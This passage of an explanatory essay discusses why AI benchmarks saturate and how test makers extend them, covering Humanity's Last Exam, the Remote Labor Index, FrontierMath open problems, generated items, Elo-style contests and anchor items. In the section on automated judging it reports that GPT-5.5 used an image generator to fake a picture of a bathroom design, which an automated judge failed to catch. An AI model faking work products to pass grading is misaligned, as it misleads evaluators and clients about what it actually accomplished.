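Scores have risen more slowly on Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in early 2025. It contains 2,500 questions from over 100 subjects. Epoch AI reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, which works out at $200 per question before other costs. Scale AI reports that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly in the first published results. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the record was 44.7% by April 2026. In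 November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model had tools, so part of the last increase may come from the harness.

A refined version called HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, replaced the original with it in its main index in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it that month. Refining a test can make high scores more trustworthy, but a leading model still scored well above the middle of this test's range from the start.

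### A test that began near its floor

Agents at first failed almost all the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which comes from the same two organisations. They attempt real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The index has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

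When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists four early systems with scores from 1.25% to 2.92%. The best and worst of these differ by only four projects, so their ranking means little. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead by nearly 50 projects.

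If all the projects were equally difficult, the standard error of an agent's ability would have fallen from 0.41 units at six successes to 0.13 at 99, because the agents improved into the range where the same projects are informative. A test maker who had removed every project that the first agents failed would have removed nearly the whole test.

Some of the improvement comes from how the agents were run rather than from better models. For the mid-2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out.

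### Harder items from longer work

The most direct way to extend a test is to add longer tasks and grade them in advance by how long they take people, as METR does. But METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, if METR could find skilled programmers free for that long. A METR employee's personal post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per task, would cost more than $1 million. That implies specialists who cost over $300 an hour.

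Adding only one or two long tasks would save money, but the results would depend heavily on each one. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or less could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, then estimated at about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

The Remote Labor Index needed no new timings because it used projects that professionals had already finished, along with the hours they spent. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success did not fall as human time rose, so those hours could not be used to grade difficulty. Agents could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Human time may still be useful for choosing harder software tasks to add, because it predicts agents' success well on software.

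A test also needs a way to judge the agents' work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models' work, and then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Score from human judges | Score from automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated how good the new ones were. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D model to notice this, and agents are still bad at using that kind of software. The test therefore still needs human judges, who add to the cost of every run. Computing costs up to $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which comes to as much as $12,000 or $36,000 for all 240 projects.

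### Open research problems

Unsolved problems in mathematics are harder than any problem a test maker could write with a known answer, and a program can sometimes check a proposed solution. For example, a program may quickly confirm that an equation has a certain property even though no expert has found such an equation. Epoch AI's collection of such problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, had 50 of them in July 2026.

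Experts can grade these problems by importance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", but they can hardly grade them by difficulty. For the first 14 problems, contributors guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would need to have an even chance of solving each one. The shortest guess was one to four weeks, and the longest was three to ten years. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement adds that mathematicians thought these guesses might be "no better than noise".

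Some of the problems may have no solution. In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI estimates that the share is very likely over 10% and probably under 40%, which would be between five and 20 of the 50. Nobody knows what a perfect score would be, and Epoch AI doesn't publish percentages for this set. The checking programs can also fail. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because the programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution, according to the change log of its *FrontierMath* open-problem collection.

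FrontierMath Erdős, a newer set, deals with both weaknesses by using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It contains 68 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent can succeed by proving or disproving a conjecture, so false conjectures also work as test items. Each agent gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, so a full run costs at most $20,400. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the problems by 29 October.

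The set still breaks item response theory's assumption that, for agents of the same ability, results on different items are independent. Three of the conjectures concern the number of colours needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Each gives a different number, so proving one would disprove the other two.

A larger difficulty is that an open problem can be used only once, because later models may learn a published solution in training. Epoch AI therefore suggests removing the solved conjectures and comparing all models on those that remain. But an older model solved none of the conjectures that were still open after its attempt, so it scores zero on the reduced set however well it did originally, and the evaluator cannot tell how much a newer model has improved. A better approach, suggested in a comment on the METR employee's post, is to give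 a fresh batch of problems to several generations of models at the same time, before any solution is public.

Even deciding whether an AI system solved a problem can be difficult. In August, a team using AI solved one of the best-known problems in Epoch AI's collection, and a team member said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first credited the solution to humans. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where people directed the work but probably could not have finished it without AI.

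### Generated items

A test maker who starts from the answer can write an item that is hard to solve but easy to mark. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but recovering them from the product can take far longer. The test maker can make the item harder by choosing larger primes.

Hernández-Orallo argues that, of the usual approaches, only this one can grade items that no existing system can solve, because IRT can't estimate an item's difficulty until somebody has solved it. C-test ONE does this for sequences at about $1.40 per draft item plus computing time, which is far cheaper than timing professionals. A set of factoring problems built from ever larger primes would measure little except factoring, and a new method could make all of them easier at once. Test makers don't yet have a comparable generator for office work or software projects.

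### Contests between agents

In a contest, the opponent takes the place of the item. The Elo system, which chess players use, gives each player a rating R and predicts results with this formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The Elo rating system is the Rasch model with the opponent's rating as the difficulty. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning, and one Rasch unit equals about 174 points. The test maker doesn't have to grade difficulty in advance, and in a game with clear rules a program can determine the winner. As agents get stronger, so do the opponents they face, so ratings in a sufficiently deep game need not reach a ceiling.

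The ratings are only relative, though. If every agent improves by one unit, all the win rates stay the same and the ratings show no progress, so the organiser needs to keep some old agents in the pool, unchanged, as fixed points. An agent that beats every other agent also has no upper limit on its rating until an opponent beats it, just as an item that every agent fails has no upper limit on its difficulty.

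A single rating can also hide how agents differ. Suppose agent A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. All three get the same rating, which predicts a 50% chance of winning every match. Contests can be costly too. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so playing ten games per pair takes 1,900 games, although the organiser can save money by mostly matching agents of similar strength.

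The same mathematics can also score ordinary work. AA-Briefcase, a 91-task test of office work listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, compares agents' results in pairs and turns the comparisons into Elo ratings. Because the agents do not make the tasks harder for one another, they can still all reach the point of doing a task perfectly, and comparisons on that task can then reflect only chance or taste.

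### Why easy items should stay

When a test maker adds harder items, keeping the easier ones costs money, but they can serve as anchors for comparing generations of agents. Suppose an old agent has θ = 0 and a new one has θ = 4. On 40 Rasch items with b = 2, the old agent should solve about five and the new one about 35. Each ability estimate has a standard error of 0.49, so the estimated gap between the agents has a standard error of about 0.7. With 40 items at b = 5 instead, the error for the new agent falls to 0.36, but the old agent has a 76% chance of solving nothing, in which case the test can't estimate the gap.

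Artificial Analysis kept only four of the nine tests in its October index unchanged from the previous version. At the same time, it launched a separate Progress Index to track models on one continuous scale. Epoch AI faced the same problem when it studied whether AI progress had sped up. For mathematics, it combined older competition problems with FrontierMath because no single test could separate models over the whole period. Epoch AI says its analysis was limited mainly by the shortage of tests that span enough generations of models.

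Easy items can also reveal failures that nobody would predict from an agent's best results. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google, consists of 544 simple prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four variants correctly in all four runs for only 85.8% of families.

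If each answer were independently right 97% of the time, a model would get all 16 answers right in 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster in certain families. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. These failure rates are probably higher than on ordinary easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries.

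Requiring repeated success also lets easy items distinguish between strong agents. If two agents solve an item 99% and 90% of the time, a single run barely separates them. If they must solve 16 similar, independent items in a row, the first will succeed 85% of the time and the second 19%. For a company that wants an agent to process thousands of invoices without supervision, that difference may matter more than whether either agent can prove a new theorem.
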